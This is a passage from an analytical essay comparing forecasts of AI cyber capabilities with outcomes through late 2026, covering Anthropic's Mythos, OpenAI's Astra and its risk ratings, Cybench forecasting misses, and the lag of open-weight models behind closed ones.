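Readers who judged the story by its events were more impressed. The forecasting company FutureSearch saw "an unnerving number of parallels" in April 2026, though its writer admitted that a story's accuracy is hard to measure. An independent project, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, sorts each prediction into one of six levels, such as "Ahead" or "Behind", and records the evidence against its own verdicts. This is fairer than picking out the memorable matches, but whether a system counts as "a good hacker" is still a matter of opinion.

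### Warnings from the companies

Company warnings came shortly before the event. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March that Fortune had obtained an unpublished Anthropic post calling Mythos "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic announced the model nine days later. People outside the company had good evidence only because of the leak, and they had hardly any time to use it.

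Anthropic then expected rivals to need 6 to 18 months to catch up. On exploitation, at least one caught up sooner. OpenAI's Astra, released in September, less than six months after the April announcement, scored more than twice as high on ExploitGym as Mythos Preview had. The two companies may have run the test somewhat differently, but Astra's lead is large. *AI 2027* had imagined rivals 3 to 9 months behind the leader, which turned out to be a better guess than Anthropic's.

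OpenAI's ratings of its own models' cyber risk also rose quickly, from low at the end of 2024 to "High" for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and "Critical" for Astra that September. OpenAI revised its rating system during that period, so the steps aren't equal in size. Still, the survey's forecasters had given only a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium during 2025.

The "High" rating was partly a precaution. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* explains that certain early-warning results can trigger it, and that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the scenarios in a test of whole attacks. A precautionary rating can give useful notice of the next level, but "High" came with no date or probability for "Critical". With no earlier case to compare, a forecaster in February could not have known whether "Critical" would follow in seven months or three years. The "Critical" rating was also a late sign that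 automated systems could find new flaws, since it came almost two years after Big Sleep found one in SQLite.

### What the errors have in common

Numerical forecasts of cyber ability were mostly too slow, including the Cybench forecast, extrapolations of both AISI trends, and Anthropic's estimate of its lead. These four misses are weaker evidence of a general bias than they seem, because the last three all concern a few models released between April and September 2026. *AI 2027*, which covered many other abilities, was too fast overall.

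Cybench stands out even within the survey, because forecasters predicted a rise of 27 points and the actual rise was 47. The same people were almost exactly right about a test of advanced mathematics, predicting 40% against an outcome of 40.7%, and were too optimistic about a programming test. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that forecasters gave. It suspects that some judged the test to be hard without extending the existing trend, and that others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm the public, which the companies did publish.

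Several of these results would have been different if people had made different decisions. Testers chose token limits, companies chose when to release models, and Anthropic's partners chose to search a great deal of software at once. A trend line through model scores leaves out these decisions, but a first find or a sudden rise in finds can depend on them as much as on the models' ability.

The predictions also barely covered new flaws, and most concerned attacks, test scores or ratings. The NCSC's forecast about zero-day discovery comes closest, but it appeared seven months after Google's team had found the SQLite flaw, so it concerned the growth of something that had already begun.

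### How quickly the ability spreads

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside the developer's control. The leading open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, so a simple forecast is that what a closed model can do today, an open-weight model should be able to do after that lag.

| Who measured | When | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | During 2025 | Several | 6 to 10 months |
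| Lyptus | Spring 2026 | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The two AISI rows come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and the last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI concluded in July that the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure is at the top of AISI's range, but it comes from different tests, so the gap had not necessarily widened again.

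The lag depends on the kind of task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the then four-month-old Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter tasks, but in long attacks on simulated networks it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. Price is unlikely to slow the spread. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

AISI cautioned that its lag figure did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. Epoch AI's October figure of six or seven months does not settle this, because counting back from mid-October gives mid-March to mid-April, and Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April. Mythos Preview was far ahead of the earlier trend, so a few weeks' difference in the lag determines whether GLM-5.3 had reached its level or was still well below it. The question matters less for finding flaws, since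 people had already used GLM-5.3 to help uncover more than 1,000 critical ones.

If open-weight models trail Astra by six to seven months, one with similar cyber ability would appear in March or April 2027. AISI's full range of 4 to 10 months widens the window to January through July. The forecast assumes that Chinese companies such as Z.ai and DeepSeek keep publishing their best models, but they could change that decision faster than any trend in ability would change.
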